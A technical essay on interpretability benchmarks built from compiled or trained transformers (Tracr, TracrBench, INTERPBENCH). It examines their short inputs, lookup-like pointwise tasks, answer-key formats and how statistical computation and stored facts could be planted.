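The vocabularies in this list have between 3 and 12 ordinary tokens, plus two special ones. *Update metadata files*, a version by iarcuschin, includes the tokens, which show that some of the tasks are simpler than their names suggest. The model that classifies tokens as positive, negative or neutral has a vocabulary of three emojis: a smiling face, a crying face and a blue book. The spam detector's vocabulary includes "click" and "now" alongside strings such as "poiVg".

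With a small vocabulary, researchers can sometimes check every possible input, which is an advantage. `frac_prevs` has at most $4^4 + 4^5 = 1{,}280$ possible inputs, but a task with a vocabulary of 8 tokens and inputs of length 10 has more than a billion.

Most tasks added later also have short inputs. In iarcuschin's list in *Add new models*, tasks such as doubling each number or testing whether it is a perfect square still allow at most 10 tokens. One exception is a second version of `frac_prevs`, which accepts up to 60. The model trained on the simplified GPT-2 circuit for "Mary" and "John" has GPT-2's full vocabulary and room for 1,024 tokens, but all its inputs are 16 tokens long.

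| Task | Longest input | Vocabulary, with special tokens | Width of residual stream | Weights in attention and MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of emojis | 10 | 5 | 4 | 384 |
| Spam detection | 10 | 14 | 4 | 384 |
| Fraction of "x" so far | 5 | 6 | 12 | 3,456 |
| Removing consecutive duplicates | 15 | 5 | 32 | 24,576 |
| Fraction of "x" so far, longer version | 60 | 28 | 120 | 345,600 |
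| Simplified "Mary" and "John" circuit | 16 | 50,257 | 64 | 2,457,600 |

The two versions of `frac_prevs` run the same three-line program, but the longer one has exactly 100 times as many weights. This growth comes from Tracr, although neither model is compiled. Gupta and colleagues set the internal size of each attention head to half its size in the compiled model, and made the residual stream as wide as all the heads together. `frac_prevs` has four heads, each with a size of half the maximum length (rounded up), so at length $L$ the stream has about $2L$ dimensions and a two-layer model has about $96L^2$ weights. Under this rule, a model that only tracks the fraction of x's would need 96 million weights at 1,000 tokens and 960 billion at 100,000.

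The suite's designers don't have to keep inputs short. SIIT can train a transformer of any width, and it worked well on the longer inputs. In the 60-token model, swapping components outside the circuit left the output correct 99.977% of the time. The short version had needed a strictness weight of 10 and the long one needed only 0.4, though the long one was also much wider and Gupta and colleagues had improved the training procedure in the meantime. The suite's inputs are therefore short partly because its designers kept a habit from the compiler.

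### What happened to the slots under compression

The compression experiment on `sort_unique` is the most direct evidence from compiled models on whether a trained network would use one slot per value if it had the choice. The program sorts a list that has no repeats. It first works out each token's place in the sorted list and stores it as `target_pos`. For the list 7, 2, 4, these places are 2, 0 and 1. A second attention head then fills each output position with the token whose `target_pos` matches that position.

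Lindner and colleagues compressed this model with a single matrix $W$. Every layer writes to the smaller residual stream through $W$ and reads from it through the transpose of $W$, and all other weights stay frozen. They trained $W$ for 300,000 steps with a loss with two equally weighted parts. One penalises wrong outputs, and the other penalises any difference from the original model's output at each layer, which directly pushes the compressed model to keep the original computation.

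Even so, the compressed model sorted almost perfectly while its layer outputs differed from the original's (cosine similarity of about 0.8), apparently because it stored `target_pos` as a single number.

A single number isn't quite enough, however, because `target_pos` is the key in the second head, and a head whose keys are single numbers can favour only the largest or the smallest. To fill the middle of the list, the head presumably also needs some nonlinear function of the position, such as the square, which PARAT adds for the same reason. Lindner and colleagues did not work out how the head used the new encoding, so this is only one possibility.

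The experiment shows that gradient descent can discard one-hot positions when space is short, even when the loss rewards keeping them. The result for `frac_prevs` is similar. Compressed to 8 dimensions, it mostly kept separate dimensions for the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, but packed the positions into overlapping directions. It discarded the other letters, which the task doesn't need. However, the researchers tested only two tiny programs under a pressure they chose, and a network with plenty of room might behave differently. I therefore read the result as evidence against assuming that slots are the natural format, but not as evidence that numbers are.

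The retrained models in INTERPBENCH may not use slots either. SIIT swaps the whole output of a head or an MLP, so it controls what information a component passes on but not the format. Many heads in the 10-token models have 5 internal dimensions or fewer, which is too few for ten separate slots. The answer key for these models lists which components belong to the circuit, but not how they encode their variables.

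### Curves in language models

A straight line and a set of slots are two extremes, and a curve lies between them. A head picks out whichever key lies furthest in the direction of its query. On a straight line only the two ends can win, but on a circle every point is the furthest in some direction. Suppose position $t$ sits at the point $(\cos 2\pi t/n,\ \sin 2\pi t/n)$. The dot product of positions $i$ and $t$ is then

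$$\cos\frac{2\pi(i-t)}{n},$$

which is highest when they match. This takes two dimensions however many positions there are.

But the circle separates positions less sharply than slots do. With slots, a match always scores 1 and everything else scores 0. On the circle, the nearest wrong position scores only 0.19 less than the right one when $n$ is 10, and 0.00002 less when $n$ is 1,000. A network can get around this by combining circles with different periods, as a clock combines a fast hand with a slow one.

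Language models seem to do something similar with numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line for overall size. They also found that intervening on the helix affected the models' answers to addition problems, and they propose that the models add two numbers by combining their rotations, as one adds hours on a clock face.

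*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Tokens vary in length, so the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. It represents this count as a point on a curve in a low-dimensional space. Attention heads then twist the curve so that the count can be compared with the line width, which gives an estimate of the room left.

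Both findings concern quantities, where nearby values should be treated similarly. They don't show that language models avoid discrete variables in general, and the type of a bracket or the identity of a name may well be closer to a category. Even the character count can be described in partly discrete terms, because Gurnee and colleagues also found families of features that each respond to a limited range of counts. An interpretability method could report these features separately and miss the single curve that connects them.

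Existing planted circuits give little information about that kind of mistake. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for finding features, because their models have too few features for a meaningful result. They suggest training future models to match an algorithm at the level of subspaces instead of whole heads. That would let researchers specify a curve as part of the ground truth.

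### Long inputs and long outputs

Length also changes the work an attention head has to do. Suppose the right token's score is higher than every other token's by $g$. With $n$ tokens, the softmax gives the right one a weight of

$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}.$$

If an attention head scores one token higher than each of the others by a gap $g$, the softmax gives that token a weight of $e^g/(e^g + n - 1)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For $g = 5$, this weight is 94% with 10 tokens, 13% with 1,000 and 0.15% with 100,000. A head that reliably retrieves a fact from a sentence can therefore fail to retrieve it from a book, unless the gap grows with the logarithm of the length.

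Compiled heads don't have this difficulty, because Tracr's factor of 100 makes the gap so large that a match outweighs any realistic number of other tokens. Compiling `frac_prevs` for longer inputs would not make it a test of long-range retrieval. Such a test needs a head with limited sharpness and many tokens that almost match, so that a method has to explain why the head attends to one of them over the others.

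Long outputs raise a different problem, because a component's effect on the next token may not show how much it mattered to the final answer. The planted models in INTERPBENCH process an input in a single pass, and an interchange intervention measures how swapping one activation changes the result. A model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers reads its own earlier output at every step. Changing one activation may change one word, which may then change the rest of the solution, or the model may recover and reach the same answer another way.

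Small errors in an explanation also add up over many steps. Training for the later INTERPBENCH models is set to stop early once accuracy reaches 99.9%, which is a strict standard for a single pass. But if an explanation predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent and never repaired, it predicts an entire 5,000-step run correctly only 0.7% of the time.

Researchers can plant an algorithm that runs over many steps, as the SAT solver shows. Because every step is an exact rule, such an algorithm would test whether a method can follow a long computation, but not whether it can handle a vague one.

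### When a short input is enough

One argument for short inputs is that models often process them with the same mechanism as long ones. For example, a model can continue a repeated passage by copying whatever followed the current token last time, whether the input has 10 tokens or 10,000. If a method can't find the attention heads that do this in a model with 10-token inputs, there is little reason to trust it on longer inputs.

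This reply works if the same components do the same job at both lengths and are still precise enough to do it. Tracr's counting trick meets the first condition but can fail the second. It represents a count $w$ as $1/(1+w)$, so the counts 9 and 10 differ by 0.009, while 99 and 100 differ by only 0.0001. With noise of about 0.001 in the residual stream, the first pair can be distinguished but the second cannot. A trained model that has to count further would need some other mechanism, and a method's success on the short version would be little evidence that it could find that mechanism.

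The interpretability method also has to scale. A researcher can read an attention pattern for 10 tokens, which has 100 entries, but not one for 100,000 tokens, which has 10 billion. A method that depends on trying every input works for `frac_prevs`, which has 1,280 possible inputs, but for hardly any task with longer inputs.

The two versions of `frac_prevs` allow a modest test of the reply, since they implement the same program for inputs of 5 and 60 tokens. They also differ in width, vocabulary and training procedure, so a change in a method's score would not be due to length alone. Gupta and colleagues added the 60-token version after their main evaluation, and their published comparison of methods includes only the 5-token one.

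## Statistical computation and stored facts

Every algorithm discussed so far follows exact rules for inputs of any length. Much of what a language model does looks less exact, and people often call it fuzzy or statistical. These words cover four different properties, some of which are much easier to plant than others.

A language model finishes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum and the final map from it to the logits is close to linear, a token's logit is roughly a sum of contributions from individual components:

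$$\ell(t) \approx \sum_c \ell_c(t), \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell(t)}}{\sum_u e^{\ell(u)}}.$$

The four properties are:

- a probabilistic output, where the correct answer is itself a distribution, such as 70% for one token and 30% for another
- graded evidence, where several components contribute limited amounts $\ell_c(t)$ to the right token and the answer depends on the total
- partial heuristics, where the model uses many rules of thumb, each for some inputs, and nothing guarantees that together they give the right answer
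- a large store of facts, where the model holds many pairs of question and answer that no shorter rule generates

Statistical computation in the strict sense combines graded evidence into a probabilistic output. But each of the four properties can occur without the other three.

The output of `frac_prevs` is probabilistic if one reads it as a prediction. If a process draws tokens independently, with fixed but unknown frequencies, the share of x's so far is the standard estimate of the probability that the next token is x, and an exact three-line program computes it. A table of capital cities stores facts, but each answer comes from a single, precise entry. A program that goes through a list of rules of thumb and applies the first one that fits uses heuristics without adding anything up.

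An algorithm that adds up graded evidence can still be exact. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 gets 0.5, 8 gets −0.5 and 7 gets −1.5. The total is positive only when the number passes both tests, so its sign always gives the right answer.

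### What RASP leaves out

RASP cannot model components that make some tokens more likely and others less likely. Lindner and colleagues say this is because RASP was designed for tasks with a discrete output sequence, whereas a language model produces a distribution over the next token. They think extending RASP might remove this limit.

RASP allows any elementwise function, so a program can run the two divisibility tests and then add the results in a third line. Tracr only rules out adding them the way a trained model does. In a trained model, dozens of heads and MLPs can write to the same logit, and the residual stream sums their contributions without a separate component for addition. Only the component that computes a variable writes to that variable's dimensions in a compiled model. Testing a method only on compiled models therefore doesn't show whether it can determine how much each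 of many components contributes to a single number.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four openly available language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They chose numbers that are each a single token, and they describe the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in the most detail.

Nikankin and colleagues first used interchange interventions to find the circuit. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, as measured by the logit of the correct answer.

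They then examined individual hidden units (neurons) inside the MLPs. For each of the four operators, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, were enough to get the arithmetic right. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operator were not important for any other.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a range of operands, or to whether an operand is even. Such patterns could combine to produce an exact answer, as three invented rules for "226 − 68" show. "Between 150 and 180" leaves 31 candidates, "ends in 8" leaves 158, 168 and 178, and "below 165" leaves only 158. No single rule computes the answer, but 158 is the only number that fits all three.

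Nikankin and colleagues automatically matched neurons to types of heuristic. A neuron was matched to a heuristic if the prompts on which it contributed most overlapped enough with the prompts that the heuristic covers. They matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons this way. They then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the prompts that the type covered fell by an average of 29% from a starting level of 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The model often still got the answer right, partly because other types of heuristic supported the same number.

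In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts that the model got wrong, but their total contribution to the correct token was slightly lower. This suggests that the strength of each contribution matters as well as which heuristics apply, though the sample and the difference in contribution are both small.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reached a much tidier explanation. They argue that attention heads move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs read the answer from it. Their evidence also has gaps. GPT-J completed 80% of the prompts with 1% of its neurons (4,587) active and the rest fixed at their averages. They couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and they acknowledge that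 a model may use other methods at the same time. A helix captured less of the relevant information than a generic statistical fit of the same size on three of the six tasks they tried.

The two explanations may partly describe the same thing. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that fires when the sum ends in 8 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads a circle with a period of 10. They disagree about whether these neurons belong to a single algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) still describes a field split between an algorithmic and a heuristic camp. *Close enough?* (2026) adds a finding by Baeumel and colleagues that models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they read a number like 347 as a single token.

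Researchers therefore have several partial explanations of how a language model adds two small numbers, but they have not agreed on an algorithm they could plant in another model.

### Facts that several mechanisms recall together

Chughtai and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual recall. They gave Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering 10 relations. They kept only prompts where the correct answer had one of the model's ten highest logits. For each component, they calculated $\ell_c(t)$, its direct contribution to the logits. For attention heads, they also split this contribution by the tokens the head was reading from.

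They found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads read from "The Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read from "is in the country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position also promote many countries, without favouring the correct one.

An invented example shows why the subject and relation heads work better together than alone. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of Italy and Rome, the relation heads add 2 to Italy, Albania and Spain, and these four are the only candidates. With the subject heads alone, Italy gets 44% and ties with Rome. With the relation heads alone, it gets 32% and ties with the other two countries. Together, the heads give Italy a score of 4 and the others 2 each, so Italy gets 71%. If every contribution were twice as large, it would get 95%. Because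 the softmax exaggerates differences between scores, a model can still favor the right answer when its components each partly support wrong ones.

The model's real outputs contain traces of this process. After the Colosseum prompt, its three highest logits were for Italy, Albania and Rome. After the Eiffel Tower prompt, they were for France, Belgium and Paris. Some subject heads also promote irrelevant facts. For example, one promotes "basketball" on a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from.

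Chughtai and colleagues don't claim to have found every mechanism or measured how much each one matters. They count a head as a subject head if it draws more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation, and they admit that such boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

They also point out that the well-known GPT-2 circuit for "Mary" and "John" leaves out how the model comes to predict a name at all. Kevin Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of the two names, which isolates the choice between them. An answer key built from that circuit would have the same omission.

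Later work complicates this account. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers and found that most attention heads contributed moderately both to promoting new answers and to suppressing ones already given. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that attention contributes more than MLPs to factual recall in models based on Qwen, but not in those based on GPT. A planted version of factual recall would therefore represent at most one family of models.

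### Planting a distribution

A probabilistic output is the easiest of the four properties to plant. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous $n-1$ tokens, using a table of probabilities. Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that a transformer can reproduce any such model exactly. They consider it a category error to treat language models as devices that accept or reject strings, as most of the theory does, because a language model is by definition a distribution over strings.

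A 4-gram model needs three heads in this construction, one to read each of the three previous tokens. The rest of the network identifies the combination and looks up its next-token probabilities. If "the quick brown" leads to "fox" with probability 0.9 and to "dog" with probability 0.1, the network outputs the logits $\ln 0.9$ and $\ln 0.1$, and the softmax turns them back into 0.9 and 0.1.

Every step of this algorithm is exact. The heads don't weigh anything, and all the uncertainty is in the table. The table also limits the size of such a model. Ten possible tokens give 1,000 combinations of three, but GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 gives about 127 trillion.

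The proof also requires heads that give exactly zero weight to irrelevant tokens. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that ordinary transformers don't have such heads. For short inputs, however, a sharpened softmax like Tracr's brings these weights close enough to zero.

### Planting facts

Facts can also be planted, in several ways. The most readable way gives each fact its own hidden units. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) contains an MLP of this kind for triples of subject, relation and attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. It has three hidden units for every pair of subject and attribute. One recovers the attribute from the other two parts, another recovers the relation, and the third recovers the subject. The MLP is always right, and anyone can look up what each unit does. But with 1,000 subjects and 1,000 attributes,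 it needs 3 million hidden units.

An associative memory is more compact, because all the facts share the same weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) modelled part of a real MLP in this way and used the idea to insert new facts into a language model. Let $k_j$ be a vector for a question and $v_{f(j)}$ the vector for its answer. The memory is a single matrix,

$$W = \sum_j v_{f(j)}\,k_j^{\top}.$$

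Looking up question $i$ then gives

$$W k_i = v_{f(i)}\,(k_i^{\top}k_i) + \sum_{t \neq i} v_{f(t)}\,(k_t^{\top}k_i).$$

If every key has length 1 and dimensions of its own, the second term is zero and the memory works like an ordinary table. With fewer dimensions, the keys have to overlap. If the overlap between "France" and "Spain" is 0.3, looking up France returns the vector for Paris plus 0.3 times the vector for Madrid. The result is still closer to Paris than to Madrid, but by a smaller margin. With thousands of keys, every lookup returns the right vector mixed with small amounts of thousands of others.

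Packing facts tightly makes an exact table look fuzzy internally, because traces of other facts mix with the one being retrieved. These traces are interference rather than graded evidence, since they do nothing to support the right answer.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, built an MLP on this principle without any training. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx),$$

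where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices $A$ and $G$ are random, and a formula gives $B$ from the list of facts. If the questions and answers have evenly spread vectors, the smallest margin by which a right answer beats a wrong one is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}},$$

for $F$ facts, $m$ hidden units, vectors of $d$ dimensions and some constant $C$. The number of facts can therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, which is as fast as information theory allows.

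Earlier, *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) showed that shallow transformers can store facts at a nearly optimal rate. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) summarises a result that the simple matrix memory can store $n$ facts using random vectors if $d^2$ is much larger than $n(\log n)^4$. Garcia and colleagues report that their most efficient variant needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the previous MLP construction to store the same number of facts.

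Inside a transformer, a fact-storing MLP has to work with imprecise inputs, because attention mixes in a little of the surrounding text. Garcia and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model must find one key among irrelevant tokens and output its value. They trained the attention layer first, froze it, and inserted an MLP that stored the facts. Even though the MLP already returned the correct value for every clean input, accuracy lagged until the margin was clearly above zero.

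An earlier paper on the same task, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), reports that transformers could use such MLPs with over 99% accuracy, even after researchers swapped in an MLP with different facts. But this required several changes to the architecture, including removing residual connections. Most circuit-finding methods assume that components communicate through a residual stream, so a suite couldn't simply adopt this design. Swapping the MLP would still be useful in a benchmark, since it changes the facts a model stores without changing its attention layers.

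### A belief that can be calculated

None of these constructions has to combine uncertain evidence. To study models that do, researchers train ordinary transformers on tokens from a hidden Markov process. The process has a hidden state that changes at random and determines the probability of each token. The model receives only the tokens, but researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden states at every step.

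Suppose there are two states. State A emits x with probability 0.8 and y with 0.2, and state B does the reverse. After each token, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and switches with 0.1. The belief $b$ that the process is in state A starts at 0.5, and an x changes it in two steps:

$$b_{\text{seen}} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8, \qquad b_{\text{next}} = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

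The probability that the next token is also an x is then $0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.644$. The same steps give the beliefs for longer sequences.

| Tokens so far | Belief in A after the last token | Belief in A after a possible switch | Probability that the next token is x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| x, x | 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| x, y | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.460 |
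| y, x | 0.584 | 0.567 | 0.540 |

This is statistical computation in the strict sense, since each token is weak evidence and the result is a probability. Order also matters, because the state may have switched after the earlier token.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer trained to predict the next token of a three-state process called Mess3. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal. The researchers found a linear map from the transformer's residual stream to the calculated beliefs that closely reproduced this fractal. Closer matches went with better predictions.

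This gives researchers a known answer about what information the model tracks, but not about which components track it. The difference is clearest if the state in the two-state example never switches. Every x then multiplies the odds of A by 4 and every y divides them by 4, so the belief depends only on how many more x's than y's there have been. After x, x, y the odds are 4 to 1 and the belief is 0.8.

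A transformer could compute this in at least two ways. A single head could average +1 for each x and −1 for each y, and an MLP could multiply the result by the number of tokens. Or one head could find the share of x's and another the share of y's, and a later layer could subtract the second from the first and multiply by the number of tokens. Both models would encode the same belief and make the same prediction on every input, so Bayes' rule can't be used to distinguish them. A method that reports one head would be right only about the first model. A programmer could write either version in RASP, which shows that the language can express simple cases of evidence-weighing.

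If the state can switch, Bayes' rule prescribes a chain of updates, one per token. A transformer can't run an arbitrarily long chain in a single pass, so it has to reach the belief some other way. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the geometry of the beliefs is the same in recurrent networks, which process one token at a time, and in transformers, where attention builds it up by moving information between positions. The linear map shows that the residual stream contains the belief, but not that later layers use it.

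Models trained on hidden Markov processes are therefore not planted circuits, but they have a partial answer key. Researchers can use them to test methods for finding which quantities a model represents, but not methods for finding the heads responsible.

### Scoring an explanation with thousands of parts

Suppose researchers did plant a computation with thousands of weak parts. Would the correct explanation be short enough to score against?

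Information theory sets a minimum length for explanations of stored facts. If a model knows 10,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,000 possible answers, any explanation that predicts all its answers needs about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. That is far too long for a circuit diagram but small for a computer file, so length alone doesn't prevent automatic scoring.

The format of the answer key is a bigger problem. In a key that lists only components, as INTERPBENCH's do, the correct entry for the MLP built by Garcia and colleagues would be "the MLP", and a method could get it right without finding any of the stored facts. Listing neurons wouldn't help, because the hidden units are random mixtures and almost all of them take part in every lookup. The formula, the random matrices' seed and the list of facts give a short and exact explanation of such a model, but they don't assign a role to each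 neuron.

Graded evidence makes circuits hard to score even when each component's function is clear. Suppose 1,000 components each add 0.01 to the difference between the logits of the right answer and its only rival. The total difference is 10, which gives the right answer a probability above 99.99%. Removing one component changes that probability by less than a millionth, so a method that tests components one at a time finds that none of them matter. Any 300 of them give a probability of 95%, so a method that looks for a small sufficient circuit may return any of a huge number of sets. The designer's list contains all 1,000. All three answers are defensible, but a score based on membership in the designer's list would count the first two as mistakes.

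A better key for such a model would record how much each component contributes to each logit. Researchers could then use a method to predict the effect of removing a particular group of components, and check the prediction against the model. The key might have millions of entries, but the designer of a planted model could generate it automatically.

Researchers can measure such contributions for arithmetic in Llama 3, but no one has an explanation that accounts for them. Nikankin and colleagues sort most of the important neurons into a few types of heuristic. But about 290 of the 3,200 neurons for each operator fit none of the types, and some neurons don't fire on prompts that their heuristic covers. Knowing which types apply to a prompt also isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. That seems to depend on how strongly the neurons promote the answer, which the list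 of types doesn't include.

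## What the existing suites actually test

The public suites leave out much of what RASP can express, and their models often do less computation than the task names suggest. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs compiled with Tracr. INTERPBENCH contains 86 models trained with SIIT. Of these, 26 are based on RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote for Gupta and colleagues, 59 come from TracrBench, and one performs indirect object identification (IOI).

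The program that removes consecutive duplicates appears both in the 16 main tasks and in the 69 that Gupta and colleagues added later, so the 85 RASP models cover 84 different tasks if the short and long versions of `frac_prevs` count separately.

### Counting the tasks

A task is pointwise if the correct output at each position depends only on the token at that position. Some tasks, such as setting every third element to zero, also depend on the token's position. A task needs attention if changing another token, or the length of the list, can change the output. For the count below, we applied these definitions to the published task descriptions, and used the models' sizes and test results where a description was ambiguous.

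| The output at a position depends on | Main tasks | Later tasks, without the repeat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token there | 8 | 43 | 51 |
| The token and its position | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Other tokens or the length of the list | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| All tasks | 16 | 68 | 84 |

61% of the tasks are pointwise, such as cubing a number, taking its sine or checking whether it is prime. Only a third need attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions and distinguishes a transformer from a plain MLP.

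Three of the main tasks were hard to classify. The first "creates a cascading effect by repeating each token in sequence incrementally". It is classified as depending on token and position because its model has three possible letters and 27 possible outputs, which fits a program that writes a letter once at the first position, twice at the second and so on up to nine. The second detects spam messages and is classified as checking each token separately, although it could involve judging the message as a whole. All the components in its circuit had identical effects in each of three tests, which suggests that there is really only one component, and one is enough only for checking tokens separately. The third counts words by their length and is classified as needing attention. Reclassifying any one of the three would change the totals by one.

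Of the 28 tasks that need attention, ten count tokens or compute their frequency. Six move tokens to other positions, for example by reversing the list. Five use a property of the whole list, such as its largest element or whether all its elements are equal. Four need only the length of the list, and three look for repeated tokens. None of the 28 requires weighing uncertain evidence.

Almost all the models output a label from a fixed set. Only three output a number: the two versions of `frac_prevs` and a model that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones.

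### Lookup tables with impressive names

According to the metadata that iarcuschin published, the cosine model has 11 ordinary input tokens and 11 output classes, and Gupta and colleagues trained it as a classifier. It only has to learn which label belongs to each token, so it never has to compute a cosine. The training loss treats all wrong labels as equally wrong, even those numerically close to the correct one.

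The models for doubling, squaring, cubing, arctangent and returning the input unchanged also have 11 ordinary tokens and 11 classes. These sizes fit inputs from 0 to 10, and so do the factorial model's 10 classes, because 0! and 1! are both 1. If each token has its own label, all six tasks are the same matching problem with different label names.

Some tasks that seem to involve spelling only require the network to look up an answer in a table. One model reverses each word, another alternates its capital letters, and a third calculates its ratio of vowels to consonants. Each of these models has a vocabulary of eight words, and each word is a single token, so the network has no access to the letters. For the first model, Python reversed the words when the compiler built the table.

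The program Thurnherr and Scheurer print for checking primes is almost entirely ordinary Python. A loop tries divisors, and a single RASP operation then applies the result to every token. The loop runs at compile time, so the network contains a list of which numbers passed the test but no procedure for division. The printed loop treats 4 as prime because it stops before trying any divisor for that number. "It checks for primes" would therefore be an incorrect explanation of a model compiled from this program, because it omits this mistake.

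The "sentiment analysis" and "spam detection" tasks are also lookups, given the tiny vocabularies described earlier. The spam detector only checks for words on a list, so it can't flag a suspicious message that contains none of them. Both names usually refer to tasks that require a model to combine many weak clues.

Pointwise tasks are therefore closer to stored facts than to algorithms, though each involves few facts. Many have about ten entries, and the largest listed in their metadata, a test for Fibonacci numbers, has 100. The facts also follow a rule, but the network doesn't need to use it.

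A pointwise program usually compiles to a single MLP, so different tasks can have the same answer key. Seven of the ten models in iarcuschin's *Add new models* have byte-identical answer-key files. These models compute arcsines, absolute values, Fibonacci numbers, sines, rounded numbers, and the nearest multiple of 3 above or below a number. Their weights differ, so a circuit-finding method still has to analyse seven separate networks, but the correct components are the same in each.

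Pointwise tasks are still good for catching false positives. A two-layer model with four heads per layer has eight attention heads, and a method that reports any of them as part of the cosine circuit is clearly wrong. But pointwise tasks can't show whether a method can trace information from one position to another, because no information moves.

### Who proposed the tasks, and who wrote the programs

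Thurnherr and Scheurer looked for simple algorithms that turn one sequence into another. They asked language models for ideas, chose the suitable ones by hand, and took other algorithms from earlier work on extracting programs from neural networks. They wanted a range of difficulty, but every task had to turn one short list into another of the same length, which alone rules out most of what people use language models for.

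They then asked GPT-4 to write the programs. It got 49 of the 121 right, and they wrote the other 72 by hand. GPT-4's limits therefore shouldn't have kept any tasks out of TracrBench, although they made the harder ones more work. Those limits probably mattered more for the 26 programs GPT-4 wrote for Gupta and colleagues, since a task it couldn't program would have needed human help.

In a later test, Thurnherr and Scheurer set aside 20 programs as examples and gave several language models the other 101 tasks, with up to five attempts each. GPT-4-turbo solved 57, or 56%, compared with 96% when it wrote the same algorithms in Python. None of the other models did better. Claude 3 Opus, for example, solved 46%.

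The failures were mostly on longer programs. When Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each task by the number of RASP operations in its program, GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 0.56 to 0.29. This implies that the programs it failed to write were on average about three times as long as those it got right. Thurnherr and Scheurer attributed the failures to the scarcity of RASP code in the models' training data, and expected later models to do better. These 2024 results are weak evidence of what current models can write, but both suites date from that period.

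The prompt may also have influenced which programs the models wrote. Its instructions were to use `aggregate` only for moving single elements, not for averaging over several positions as `frac_prevs` does, though counting was still allowed. Averaging over many tokens is the closest ordinary RASP comes to pooling evidence, so the prompt discouraged the programs that would have been most useful for testing evidence pooling.

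Every program then had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the right output on 1,000 random inputs of up to 10 elements, according to a separate Python function.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which rejects some programs that wouldn't compile to an equivalent transformer.
4. It compiles without errors such as a division by zero.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

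These checks make the answer keys more reliable, but they also restrict the suite to programs that Tracr handles well. Most of the programs contain 3 to 10 RASP operations, counting a mention of the input tokens as an operation. A few are much longer, with up to 43 operations, and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters.

### Why only 59 TracrBench programs entered INTERPBENCH

Gupta and colleagues don't explain why INTERPBENCH has models for only 59 of the 121 programs, but the pattern of missing programs gives some clues. Of the 59 programs with models, 58 match one of the 101 that Thurnherr and Scheurer list with descriptions. The other replaces a particular token with another and may come from the 20 example programs.

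| Type of task | Programs in TracrBench's list | Of these, with a model in INTERPBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 43 | 40 |
| Token and position | 9 | 3 |
| Needs attention | 49 | 15 |

Almost half of the listed programs need attention, but only 15 of those 49 have a model in INTERPBENCH, compared with 40 of the 43 pointwise programs. If Gupta and colleagues had drawn 58 programs at random, we would expect about 28 to need attention. Sorting, computing the median and checking for palindromes are all missing from INTERPBENCH. TracrBench already contained working programs for a better mix, so INTERPBENCH's heavy share of pointwise tasks is not only a result of what people can write in RASP.

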